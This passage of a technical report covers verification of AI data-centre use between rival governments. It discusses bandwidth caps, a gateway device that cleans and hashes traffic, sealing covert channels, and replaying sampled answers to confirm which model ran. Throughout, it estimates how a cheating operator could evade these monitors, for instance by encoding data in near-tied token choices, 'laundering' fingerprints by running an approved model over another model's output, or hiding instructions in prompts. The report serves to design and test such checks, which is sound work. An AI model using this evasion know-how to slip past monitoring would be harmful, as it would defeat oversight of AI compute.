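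Neither obstacle would do much to hinder training a smaller model. The 671-billion-weight model would need about 5.4 terabytes for training, which fits in one pod. Every pod would also need the same averaged update, so it would hardly matter which pod received a given copy first. Lucid Computing expects the cap and the router to keep such runs from spreading efficiently over many pods, but on Scher and Thiergart's assumptions the exchanges between pods would use only about a ninth of the permitted bandwidth. A test with real low-communication training on a few dozen pods could help settle whether the cap would limit such runs.

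### Training that looks like inference

The calculations so far cover pre-training, in which every weight changes at every step, but developers now do much of their work in other ways.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes a prover that generates attempts on the monitored 95 per cent of its chips and calculates the updates on a hidden 5 per cent. If the 200,000 accelerators in the example data centre were the monitored part, the prover would need only about 10,500 hidden ones. The attempts would leave the pods as text at the same rate as customers' answers.

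The prover would still have to send the updated weights back to the pods. Sending a full set for the 671-billion-weight model would take about 15 days at one megabyte a second, but only three hours at Lucid Computing's 125 megabytes a second. A tight cap could therefore slow reinforcement learning considerably if the developer had to replace all the weights.

Adapter training gets round that by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of additional ones, most often with a method called LoRA. An adapter with a thousandth as many weights as the model would take up 1.3 gigabytes and reach a pod in about 22 minutes at one megabyte a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list adapter training and reinforcement learning as open problems for bandwidth limits. A developer could also use the capped pods to write training data for a model trained elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart note that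 if producing such data came to make up most of the cost of training, a cap would restrict only a small part of the work.

Training inside a single pod crosses no capped link. By Lucid Computing's figures, a pod with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory could hold a model of about 1.7 trillion weights during training. The pod could perform 9 × 10²⁴ operations a year, which is too few to train such a model well but enough to make large changes to an existing one. Smaller pods would reduce this risk but would serve large models less efficiently. Faster chips make the problem worse every year, as Cankaya's forecast for a single NVL576 rack suggests.

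### Loading a model and controlling the limiter

A pod also has to load its model, which would take 75 days for Llama 3.1 at 125 kilobytes a second. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. A prover could also use these full-speed periods to exchange training updates between pods, but it would have to train for about 17,000 ten-second steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 that researchers have tested.

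Loading a model sends data in only one direction, so the verifier can narrow the opening further by having the switch speed up only incoming traffic. A pod then can't use the faster connection to send out the results of any training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also suggest loading the weights onto a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that the model is permitted before passing it on. That would be safer but would make the cap less simple, since the two sides would again have to agree on a machine that handles the prover's secrets.

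Who controls the limiter matters more than any of these settings. In the July experiment, the traffic-measuring program ran on the machines it measured. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable", since a prover could change the numbers. The program also monitored only the main network card and the connections inside each node, so data could have left unnoticed over a management network. Because it took readings 15 seconds apart, a prover could have sent short bursts between them until the hourly alarm went off. A device that physically can't exceed its speed limit doesn't depend on readings in this way.

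Amodo has built a hardware prototype that limits bandwidth for each tray of chips, using network cards with their own processors. Lucid Computing suggests putting two limiters on the same cable, one made by each side. The slower device sets the speed, so neither side has to trust the other's. Pairing recorders in this way is harder, because each side would worry about what the other's device did with the data.

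The limit would still depend on physical security. Scher and Thiergart suggest metal enclosures around the pods to block hidden radio transmitters. They cite a demonstration in which researchers trained a small model over links of 500 megabits a second, about the speed of a 5G phone. O'Gara and colleagues add that the prover might need to tamper with only a few devices. Each group of pods could average its own gradients, and one compromised device could then carry the combined result to the next group.

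### Promises that a cap can support

A bandwidth cap best suits a promise like "these 150,000 accelerators will take no part in a large pre-training run". The verifier would need physical limiters, a count of the chips in each pod, and a cap that it reviews as training methods improve. A cap is too weak to verify a promise to do no training of any kind, because adapter training and small runs can stay inside a pod.

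Small pods can also help enforce a limit on the size of models in use. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s. An operator whose chips were in groups of four, with very slow links between groups, could not practically serve such a model. The operator could still fit a somewhat larger model than the drafters of the limit intended by storing each weight in fewer bytes.

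A cap gives the verifier almost no evidence about whether customers are getting the approved model. In the example data centre, the untested model B could send answers to the same customers at the same rate as model A, and every reading would look normal. A cap is equally little help in checking a ban on using an approved model for cyberattacks, or a rule that 70 per cent of computing must serve outside customers. To check these commitments, the verifier needs a record of the answers.

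Lucid Computing presents its design as a first phase, for use while engineers are still developing recorders and replay. Some of the changes it requires of the operator would remain useful later. For example, pods could no longer search the web or run code themselves, and would have to send each such request to a separate system outside the pod. Dividing the chips into pods with one narrow link each would also leave a recorder far fewer cables to cover.

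## Recording traffic without reading it, and closing covert channels

A recorder on a data centre's links has to protect the prover's secrets from the verifier and stop the prover from sending out secret results in disguise. Cankaya and colleagues try to do both with their Secure Gateway Device (SeGaDev), which cleans the traffic, hashes it and forwards it.

### One packet through the gateway device

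When a model streams its answer to a customer, the server can wrap each new token in a small structured message, the payload, and send it in a packet. The packet also has headers, which network equipment uses to deliver it. These include port numbers, which keep different connections on one machine separate, and sequence numbers, which let the receiver put packets in order.

The packet reaches the gateway device as plain text, before the operator encrypts it for the internet. Inside the device, an "active warden" rewrites the headers, because software can choose some header values freely and use those choices to carry a message. If a field has two acceptable values, each new connection can carry one secret bit. At 1,000 connections a second, that single field could leak 125 bytes a second, or about 10 megabytes a day. The warden therefore overwrites every such field. It fills padding with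 zeros and puts random values in fields that have to be unpredictable. One of these is the number from which a connection starts counting, since an attacker who could guess it might hijack the connection.

The machines at each end still have to communicate, so the warden keeps a table of its changes. Suppose a server's sequence numbers start at 1,000 and the warden changes this to 7,500. The warden then adds 6,500 to every later sequence number in that direction and subtracts 6,500 from the acknowledgements that come back. Each connection needs about 200 bytes of memory.

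At full load, the example data centre writes about 12 million answers at once if each customer receives a token every 30 milliseconds. With one connection per answer, split among 780 pods, that is about 15,000 connections for each device. NetWarden, which researchers at Rice University built from a programmable network switch in 2020, could track 200,000 connections.

The warden then holds packets for a short time, for example 10 milliseconds, and releases them on a fixed schedule at the link's full speed, so that a prover can't signal by sending packets slightly early or late. It also sends them out as newly generated light, which removes any message in the colour or polarisation of the original.

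A hash processor receives a copy of the payload. It ignores the headers because operators rarely store them for long, and nobody could reproduce a hash that included them once they were deleted. The processor computes a single hash over the payloads of an agreed number of packets. Current hardware can do this easily. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that twelve copies of a standard hashing circuit could process about 410 gigabits a second while using 13 per cent of a $4,000 FPGA.

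The hash then travels to the verifier on a separate optical fibre. It carries no timestamp, because the last digits of a precise time could hide a message. Each side records when the hash arrives instead. The prover stores the plain text. Meanwhile, the packet continues to the operator's own equipment, which encrypts it and sends it to the customer.

### How many packets to put in one hash

The prover has to know which answers each hash covers. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and the model writes two answers, one of 120 tokens and one of 70. The first hash covers all of the 120-token answer and the first 30 tokens of the 70-token answer. The remaining 40 tokens fall under the next hash. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the prover sends both answers to the auditing environment, which rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them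 again.

Larger groups save storage but require more computation for each challenge. A single hash for a month's traffic would take up almost no space, but checking it would mean recomputing a month's work.

Very small groups would let the verifier guess what customers are reading. A typical model chooses from a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If a hash covered one bare token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 and look for the match. With a chip as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin, it could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month, enough for every possible sequence of three tokens and about a third of all sequences of four. Real text is more predictable. If only 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, a month would be enough for almost any sequence of up to

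log₁₀₀₀(5.2 × 10²⁰) ≈ 7 tokens.

Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together. The identifiers and times in today's messages also make guessing harder. A prover that standardised these fields to save storage would lose that protection and have to rely on larger groups of tokens or packets.

### How each side watches the other's chips

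The verifier relies on the hashes, so it supplies the hash processor. That puts a rival's chip inside the prover's building, where it reads customers' messages in plain text. The prover can accept this if it sees everything the chip sends out. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the prover an exact copy of every hash. Since the prover also has the payloads, it can compute the same hashes and detect whether the processor sent stolen text in place of a hash.

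The verifier's processor might still hide a message in the timing of the hashes or in the light that carries them, so the hashes pass through a re-timing device that the prover supplies. Because this device could alter the hashes, another splitter returns a copy of its output to the verifier's processor, which compares the copy with what it sent. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, stop either side from sending signals back along the fibres it uses for monitoring.

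| Part | Who relies on it | What the other side fears | How the other side checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash processor | Verifier | It leaks plain text | The prover recomputes every hash |
| Re-timer for the hashes | Prover | It changes or drops hashes | The verifier's processor compares input and output |
| Active warden | Neither has to trust it | It hides messages in headers or edits answers | Both sides watch its output |

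Cankaya warns in his research note that a warden supplied by the verifier could edit answers, because all of the prover's communication with its own machines would pass through a rival's device. The prover could put passive taps before and after the warden to confirm that it changed only the headers and timing.

Two problems remain on the hash link. First, the verifier's processor could send a wrong hash on purpose, and each such "fault" could leak one bit to the verifier. *A system overview* proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate if the equipment exceeds it. Second, the verifier's processor needs a way to raise an alarm if it finds that the prover's re-timer has altered a hash. The prover must not be able to block the alarm, and the alarm must not be able to carry stolen secrets. The same draft lists this as an open question.

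### Flipping a coin with a rival

The warden needs a steady supply of random numbers for the headers. The prover could use numbers it chose to send messages, and the verifier's equipment could do the same to leak the prover's secrets. A coin-flip protocol produces numbers that neither side controls.

Suppose that the two sides need four random bits. The prover's generator picks 1011 and the verifier's picks 0110. Before revealing its number, each sends the other a hash of it. The hash has to include a long random string as well, because there are only 16 four-bit numbers and the other side could simply hash them all. Once both hashes have arrived, the generators reveal their numbers and strings, and each checks the other's against the hash. They then combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match:

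1011 XOR 0110 = 1101.

If the verifier's generator had received 1011 before choosing its own number, it could have forced any result, such as 0000 by also picking 1011. Exchanging hashes beforehand prevents this, because a changed number would no longer match its hash. As long as one side picks at random, all 16 results are equally likely, whatever the other side does. A generator could still withhold its number when the result was unfavourable, but the other side would notice.

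In the gateway device, the generators prepare long lists of these numbers in advance, so packets never have to wait for a coin flip. The warden must use the numbers in order. Both sides' devices have the next number and can check through their splitters that the warden used it. The verifier's staff must not learn the numbers, because they could use them to hijack the prover's connections. The verifier's generator must therefore be watched as closely as the hash processor.

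### Why the two sides can't share a trusted chip

A single chip that both governments trusted would make most of this unnecessary, but it is hard to prove that a chip contains nothing harmful. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of some of its transistors. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. Saboteurs could also tamper with a circuit design bought from another company, or swap the piece of silicon inside the package. A software update cannot repair any of these flaws.

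Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 Oxford survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that none of the methods it examined for verifying chip design and manufacture was sufficient alone against a highly capable attacker. According to *A system overview*, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust to inspect warheads, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A network tap can't be that simple, because even the part that turns light into bits needs a sophisticated signal processor.

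Both sides have to trust the splitters and isolators, but these contain no transistors or software. An inspector can examine a splitter under a microscope. The draft also recommends making such parts easy to swap, so that either side can take one to a laboratory without warning. Each government still needs processors it trusts for its own side, which is difficult, but it doesn't have to convince its rival that they are safe.

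### What could still get through

A covert channel is a way to pass information through or around a monitored link without the monitor detecting it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much information could still get through the gateway device after each defence.

| Where a message could hide | Defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Packet headers | Zeros or jointly chosen random numbers | Little beyond the opening and closing of connections |
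| Timing and order of packets | Fixed schedule, number and order | The opening and closing of connections |
| Answers that break off | Checks for suspicious failure rates | About 1 kilobit a day |
| Words of the answers | Replay of a sample | Up to 40 megabits a second |

Holding packets for 10 milliseconds does not by itself remove the timing channel. A 100-gigabit link can carry about 625,000 small packets in that time. If the prover could choose how many to send, the number sent in each period would carry about 19 bits, or 1,900 bits a second. The order of different customers' packets could carry far more. The warden can therefore give every connection a set number of packets in each period, always in the same order. A connection that delivers one token every 30 milliseconds would often have nothing to send in a 10-millisecond period, so the device would presumably have to send filler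 or use longer periods.

Answers that break off early are harder to control because the verifier can't tell a real fault from a deliberate signal. When Meta trained Llama 3, it had roughly one unexpected interruption for every 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the example data centre would have 96 a day. The point at which an answer of up to 8,000 tokens stops can carry about 13 bits, so 96 interruptions could carry roughly a kilobit a day. This estimate counts only hardware failures, and software errors and dropped connections are probably more common. The warden could also cut off some answers at random to make the prover's signals harder to read, but this would make the service worse for customers.

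Diagnostic readings are another problem, because auditors can replay a calculation but not a chip's temperature. The two sides would have to agree on rules for such data, for example that the operator rounds the readings and sends them less often. Even then, if each of the 200,000 accelerators sent one reading a minute with three bits of detail that nobody could check, the readings could together carry 10 kilobits of hidden data a second. The gateway device lets this data through but hashes it, so auditors can later check whether the operator sent more than the rules allow.

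The gateway device does much less to control incoming data. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* explains that it would be hard to rewrite customers' prompts and images in real time without changing their meaning or making the service worse. A prover could therefore start a secret job by hiding instructions in apparently normal requests, and the device would only limit how much of the result could get out.

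### The largest remaining channel

The words of the answers could carry far more hidden data than the other channels. When auditors replay an answer, tiny rounding differences between machines can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The auditors therefore have to accept either token, and a prover could encode a message by choosing between them.

Cankaya and colleagues base their estimate on a 2025 study by Rinberg and colleagues, who tested a replay method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. A completely free choice from that vocabulary carries about 17 bits. With a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, the method left a cheat less than 0.5 per cent of this capacity:

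0.005 × 17 ≈ 0.1 bits per token.

For the example data centre at full load, that gives

0.1 × 400 million = 40 million bits a second, or 40 megabits.

A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so sending it out would take

8 trillion ÷ 40 million = 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days.

Without replay, a prover that filled its answers with arbitrary tokens could send the same file in about 20 minutes. Replay extends this to 2.3 days, which is still short compared with the months an agreement might last.

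The estimate assumes the worst case, in which every accelerator produces answers all the time and the prover hides data in every answer. The prover would also need software that hid data at close to the theoretical limit without disturbing the service. It could collect the data easily enough, because all the answers pass through its own equipment after leaving the gateway device. If the prover used only a tenth of the answers, perhaps because demand was low, the transfer would take 23 days.

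Besides weights, a cheat could smuggle out the answers of a secret model, sent as bare token numbers of two to four bytes each. A channel of 40 megabits a second could carry 1.25 to 2.5 million tokens a second, the output of 625 to 1,250 accelerators. That is less than 1 per cent of the site's accelerators, but it would be a substantial secret inference service.

The channel would shrink towards zero if auditors could reproduce every answer exactly, since they would then accept only one token at each point. For that, the prover would have to record details such as the software version and how many requests the machine processed together. Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work showing that exact reproduction is possible with little loss of speed.

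They also suggest letting the warden help choose each token. The server would send the warden the scores of about 50 likely tokens, and the warden would add just enough noise to mask the rounding differences before choosing. This would add a delay of a few microseconds, compared with the roughly 30 milliseconds it takes to produce a token. However, the scores would add about 400 kilobytes a second for each accelerator, or 80 gigabytes a second for the example data centre, which is as much data as all the answers it streams. The warden would also become more complicated, and so harder to inspect.

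The importance of exact replay may explain why published estimates differ so widely. In his April 2026 note, Cankaya guessed that a site with 100,000 accelerators would still have about 100 bits a second of covert capacity once the verifier could derive the outputs from the recorded inputs and had restricted everything else. Sending out a terabyte at that rate would take about 2,500 years. He calls the numbers behind this estimate informed guesses at best, partly because he had no data on the contents of real traffic at the edge of an AI data centre.

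### Closing every other way out of the building

All these limits apply only to the monitored fibres, so they mean little unless someone also seals the rest of the site.

Cankaya changed his mind about how hard covert channels would be to close. In April he judged that radio, sound and similar channels posed negligible risk with rudimentary defences, and put the fastest published example at about 1,000 bits a second from three metres away. A month later, his longer survey, MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), reported that radio emissions from ordinary memory chips had carried 300,000 bits a second at very close range. He would expect some channels to reach megabits a second if the prover could hide its own hardware in the servers. The survey covers radio waves and light; sound in air, solid materials and cooling water; electrical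 signals in power cables and coolant; and people who carry devices in or out.

The proposal aims to limit covert traffic to a few kilobits a second rather than block it completely, which makes the defences much cheaper. At 5 kilobits a second, sending out a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take three and a half years.

The limit follows from a basic result of information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem. It gives the highest rate C at which a channel can carry information:

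C = B × log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the range of frequencies available, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise. The verifier can reduce C by weakening the signal or by adding noise. To hold a channel one gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit a second, for example, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. Some existing secure rooms weaken radio signals far more than that. AI racks are harder to enclose, since they need large openings for air, power and cables, so MIRI combines simpler enclosures with other defences.

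In the example design, a sheet-metal enclosure surrounds each group of eight racks, and anything that passes through the wall follows a path with at least two right-angle bends. Metal sheets separate the racks, and a jammer inside produces radio noise that the prover can't predict. The verifier controls both the jammer and a sensor that monitors for forbidden signals, so it can switch off the noise briefly at unpredictable times, or subtract the known noise from the sensor's readings. Ordinary radios have used subtraction to reduce such noise about 8,000-fold.

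Other parts of the design close covert channels through cables, pipes and floors. Filters remove signals from the power lines. Cooling water falls through air into a transparent tank, and the gap interrupts sound and electrical signals. Racks stand on supports that absorb vibration, above glass plates that would shatter if anyone drilled up from below. Guards control access, and inspectors arrive unannounced to look for hidden transmitters.

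MIRI estimates that the parts for an enclosure holding eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000. At $4 million a rack, that is 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the cost of the equipment inside. If the example data centre used racks of 72 accelerators, it would need about 350 enclosures, and the parts would cost between $12 million and $52 million in total. The range is wide mainly because manufacturers build suitable power filters largely by hand, and nobody knows what they would cost in large numbers. The survey calls the estimate a work in progress.

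The figure also leaves out guards and inspections, which could cost more than the enclosures. Each inspection that took ten racks apart could destroy $40 million worth of hardware. If the prover had hidden transmitters in 1 per cent of the racks (about 28), a random sample of ten would have a less than 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of including at least one of them. The inspectors would then still have to recognise the transmitter. The survey leaves open whether a thorough teardown would favour the inspector or a cheating prover.

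Leaks of a few kilobits a second may also be more harmful than they sound. The target applies to each rack or group of racks, and the example data centre has hundreds of groups. If 350 enclosures each leaked 5 kilobits a second, the total would be 1.75 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in about 53 days. The outer walls and the guards would have to prevent anyone from collecting all those signals. Even a single 5-kilobit-a-second leak could carry 150 to 300 tokens a second, enough for a secret chat service with five to ten users at a time.

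### What engineers have built so far

When Cankaya and colleagues published the design in April 2026, nobody had built the complete gateway device. Their Python simulation of it handled about 39 megabits a second, while a pod of 256 accelerators in the example data centre would send about 820 megabits a second, 21 times as much. Dedicated hardware would be far faster than the simulation, and other teams have already built several of the parts. NetWarden, for instance, cleaned traffic on 100-gigabit links, but its designers assumed that everyone trusted the device's owner.

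*A system overview*, a later draft, reports that no one has yet built an active warden directly into the circuits of an FPGA. Cankaya considers building one among the projects most ready for engineers to start. A treaty would probably need this kind of warden, because NetWarden's programmable switch offers less protection against supply-chain sabotage.

Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes placing a hashing device behind a tap that captures everything on a link. The engineers first have to decide what to hash, with options ranging from whole packets to reconstructed messages. Hashing only payloads, as the gateway device does, is one option, but other parts of the verification system may need a different one.

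Cankaya and colleagues suggest a small demonstration of the whole device, with one server running a model, one FPGA-based gateway and one server for verification. They expect the parts to cost less than a few engineers' wages for a few months. Security specialists could then try to smuggle data out, which would begin to replace the current estimates with measurements. The enclosures need a similar test. Their design came from three weeks of research, and MIRI expects governments to want a prototype and a serious attempt to defeat it before they rely on the design.

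## Replaying a sample to confirm which model ran

The boundary recorder's hashes let auditors confirm what customers received, but not which model generated it. To check the model, auditors have to give the same requests to the declared model and see whether it produces the same text.

### One challenge from start to finish

Suppose the operator of the example data centre declares that model A answered every customer last Tuesday. In the procedure from *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the verifier picks one of that day's hashes at random and sends its choice to the auditing environment inside the data centre over a one-way optical fibre. The fibre has a laser only at the sending end and a light detector only at the receiving end. The prover also monitors the fibre through splitters to confirm that nothing comes back.

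The prover then supplies all the answers the hash covers, the requests that led to them, the manifest lines that describe them, and the technical details auditors need to repeat the computation, all of which stay inside the building.

The auditing machines hash the traffic again and compare the result with the hash the verifier holds. If the two match, the machines load model A, whose weights must match the hash in the declaration, and give it the same requests. They compare its answers with the recorded ones, and can also screen the exchange for forbidden uses. They release a result only if their verdicts agree. If every check passes, the verifier learns only that the hash it picked passed.

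A prover fails the challenge if it can't produce the data or produces data with a different hash. If the replayed answer differs from the recorded one, the two sides investigate, because another model may have written the original, the prover may have recorded a technical detail wrongly, or a machine may have malfunctioned. They also investigate if the auditing machines disagree, in which case no verdict is released.

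### How many answers to check

Suppose that a forbidden model wrote a share p of the answers. A randomly chosen answer is then legitimate with probability 1 − p, and k independently chosen answers are all legitimate with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of picking at least one forbidden answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 0.1 per cent of the answers are forbidden and the verifier checks 3,200, the chance is

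1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96 per cent.

The formula does not include the size of the data centre, so 3,200 checks would give the same confidence at a site ten times as large. One accelerator in the example could do all of these checks in under an hour, because at 2,000 tokens an answer the auditors have to reproduce only 6.4 million tokens.

But 0.1 per cent of the example data centre's requests is still about 17 million a day, out of roughly 17 billion, if answers are about 2,000 tokens long. Writing that many answers would take 200 accelerators working all day. A government could run a disinformation campaign, or help its hackers prepare attacks, with far fewer answers.

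To catch smaller violations, the verifier has to replay a larger share of all answers. If it replays a share f and the prover sends m forbidden answers, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. For a 95 per cent chance, f has to be about 3/m. The table applies this to one day at the example data centre, assuming that replaying an answer takes as much computing as producing it did.

| Forbidden answers in a day | Answers to replay | Accelerators needed for replay |
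|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 3,000 | Less than 1 |
| 1 million | 51,000 | Less than 1 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 million | About 60 |
| 1,000 | 51 million | About 600 |
| 100 | 500 million | About 6,000 |

Replaying 0.3 per cent of the traffic, on about 600 accelerators, would probably be affordable. Replaying 3 per cent might not be, and even that would usually miss a prover that sent only ten forbidden answers. With 3,200 checks a day, the verifier would have a 95 per cent chance of catching a prover within one day if it sent about 17 million forbidden answers that day. If the violation continued for 30 days, the verifier would have the same chance of catching a prover that sent about half a million a day.

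The formula also assumes that replaying a forbidden answer always exposes it. If replays exposed only half of these answers, 3,200 checks would detect the 0.1 per cent violation 80 per cent of the time instead of 96. Because the verifier picks hashes rather than requests, p is the forbidden share of the traffic, which a prover could reduce by keeping forbidden answers short.

*A system overview* recommends checking small units of work, such as single forward passes, rather than whole answers or batches. Each check takes less compute, so the same auditing machines can do more checks.

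### Why an honest replay can differ

Computers store most of a model's numbers with only a few significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might have to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

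An accelerator splits sums of thousands of numbers among many small circuits and then combines their results. The order in which it adds the numbers can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is processing together. The same request may therefore give very slightly different results at busy and quiet times.

Rounding differences usually don't change the text. Before writing each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the top score is often well ahead of the rest. But if "large" scores 14.201 and "big" scores 14.200, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order. Since each token depends on the ones before it, the rest of the answer may change as well. After a few hundred words, two honest runs of the same model can read quite differently.

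Most chat services also choose among the likely tokens at random, which makes answers more varied. The software starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of random choices. The prover therefore has to keep the seed for each answer. It shouldn't be free to choose the seed, because it could try many until one gave the words it wanted.

### Tests that tolerate small differences

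A statistical test allows for a few mismatches caused by rounding and checks whether there are more than rounding can explain. *A system overview* cites DiFR ("divergence from reference"), a method from 2025. The auditors give the declared model the request and the recorded answer. At each position, they compute which token the model would have chosen next, given the same seed and the recorded tokens up to that point.

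One changed token no longer affects the rest of the comparison, because the model always continues from the recorded text. The check is also fast, because accelerators can process all the tokens of an existing text at once but have to generate new text one token at a time. If the declared model wrote the answer, nearly all the tokens should match, and any mismatches should be between tokens to which the model gives almost equal probability. If another model wrote it, the auditors should find many tokens that the declared model would not have chosen.

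DiFR reports tests on quantised models, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. These are hard to detect because their output is usually much like the original model's. With 300 tokens of output, DiFR gave a four-bit version a more suspicious score than an honest run in more than 99.9 per cent of comparisons. A completely different model should be easier to detect. A one-word answer, however, provides little evidence of which model ran.

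Auditors need less text if they can also compare the model's intermediate results, known as activations. A second version of DiFR compresses these into small fingerprints and needs only two tokens for the same accuracy. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses another kind of fingerprint, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the underlying values from Llama 3.1-8B. In the paper's tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the auditors used a different type of GPU. The example data centre would produce about 3.2 gigabytes of these fingerprints a second, equal to 4 per cent of the text it streams.

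Fingerprints alone do not prove that the declared model chose the tokens. A prover could let the untested model B write an answer, run the approved model A over the finished text, and file A's genuine fingerprints. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) calls a similar trick "laundering". Auditors therefore also have to check whether A would have chosen the same tokens, because it would not have chosen many of B's.

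The test's tolerance also leaves open the covert channel in the words of the answers, which could carry up to 40 megabits a second at the example data centre. Tightening the test would reduce the leak but produce more false alarms.

### Reproducing the rounding errors

Exact replay removes the need for tolerance by repeating every addition in its original order. According to *A system overview*, the auditors need to know:

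- the type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the format that the operator used;
- how the operator divided the model among its chips;
- the versions of all the software, including any custom code;
- the number of requests in each batch that the chips processed together.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference, and recording it takes little space. If each of the 200,000 accelerators recorded its batch size as a four-byte number every 30 milliseconds, the log would grow by about 27 megabytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes a second of streamed text.

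The auditors do not need the same kind of chip as the prover. Cankaya has written an emulator, a program that imitates the order in which a particular accelerator adds numbers, and has used it to reproduce the arithmetic of Qwen3 4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. He did not try to make the emulator fast. This may not matter if the auditors replay 3,200 answers a day, since 37 machines could keep up even if emulation took 1,000 times as much machine time as the original computation. At that speed, replaying 51 million answers a day would take nearly 600,000 machines, so a verifier that wanted to catch small violations would need much faster software or the same chips as the prover.

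Exact replay also requires all of the operator's software to behave reproducibly, including the main AI framework, the mathematical libraries, the code that connects the chips and the compiler that tunes programs for each chip. Some of this software belongs to companies that do not publish it, and an update to any part could change the results without anyone noticing. An operator might have to freeze its software or retest it after every update. This burden would fall on honest operators as well as cheats, and would give both a reason to move serious work to machines outside the verification system.

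Cankaya replies that inference software normally gives identical results if the conditions stay the same. When he ran the same requests repeatedly, he found that the only random differences came from operations in which several circuits update the same number in whatever order they finish. Operators can avoid such operations, and they can update their software as often as they like if they record which version produced each answer. Some developers already go further because training is more stable when results are reproducible. Cankaya gives the example of DeepSeek's V4, whose inference code produces the same result at any batch size.

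This is a good answer for a large service that runs a few models on standard software. It is less convincing for a company that rewrites its code every week. A demonstration with 4 billion weights also does not show how much work it would take to reproduce a model hundreds of times larger, spread over dozens of chips. Until somebody tries replay at that scale, a verifier could use exact replay where the operator's software allows it, and elsewhere use statistical tests and accept a larger covert channel.

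### A room that both sides can trust

The auditing environment handles the prover's weights, code and customers' messages, which are what the prover most wants to protect. The verifier, however, can't rely on a verdict from the prover's own computers. *A system overview* therefore proposes at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They use different hardware and software from different suppliers. Each cluster receives the same data through optical splitters and reaches its own verdict, and a verdict leaves the room only if all of them agree.

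To force a false pass, a prover would have to corrupt the verifier's and the third party's clusters as well as its own. A verifier trying to steal weights through its cluster would have to get them out, and the prover sees everything that leaves. The arrangement is much weaker if the clusters share a flaw, for example because all three use the same open-source library.

Three clusters can agree on every detail only if they calculate in exactly the same way. A system called Verde achieves this across several types of Nvidia GPU by fixing the order of operations and storing numbers with more digits. The auditors could instead have each cluster decide pass or fail separately and compare only those results, although a borderline answer might then pass on one cluster and fail on another.

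The draft also divides the work inside each side's cluster between two machines, because a chip simple enough to inspect thoroughly can't run a large model. A simple, trusted machine called the instructor gives the request and the weights to a fast, untrusted machine called the executor, but withholds the result the prover claims. The executor does the calculation and returns its own result, and the instructor compares it with the prover's.

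To pass a false claim, a compromised executor would have to return the claimed result, which it has never received. Tests like DiFR complicate this, because the executor has to read the recorded answer to check it, and a compromised one could copy each token back. The instructor would then have to withhold something else, such as a fingerprint of the activations that the prover recorded during the original run.

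Nuclear arms control offers precedents for releasing a verdict without the evidence behind it. An inspector may want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the radiation readings would reveal secrets of its design. Two systems, CIVET and TRIS, therefore put an "information barrier" between the detector and the inspector. CIVET analyses the readings with jointly written software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows only a go or no-go result. TRIS uses custom hardware for a single operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

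An AI audit can't copy these designs directly, because running a language model takes vastly more computing than comparing two spectra, so the draft uses several mutually untrusted machines instead of one that everyone trusts. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft have long used computers that compare results before acting, but mostly to guard against breakdowns rather than sabotage. TrustGuard, a research design, is a closer match. It uses a small "sentry" chip to repeat an untrusted processor's arithmetic before letting any output through. The prototype's circuit description was only 3,543 lines long, short enough for formal checking.

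The auditing room needs tighter sealing than the data centre around it. A leak of a few kilobits a second may be tolerable from the prover's servers, but the verifier's machines in the room hold the prover's secrets, and one leaked bit would be enough to reveal whether a particular company was a customer. The verdict also has to be short. If the room releases a pass or fail for each of 3,200 answers, it sends out 3,200 bits a day that a compromised machine might manipulate, whereas a single verdict on the whole batch is one bit. The room could hold as few as three racks, which makes strict protection practical. But a country with fifty data centres would need either fifty such rooms, any of which might leak, or a shared one to which operators would have to send their most secret data.

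### Zero-knowledge proofs

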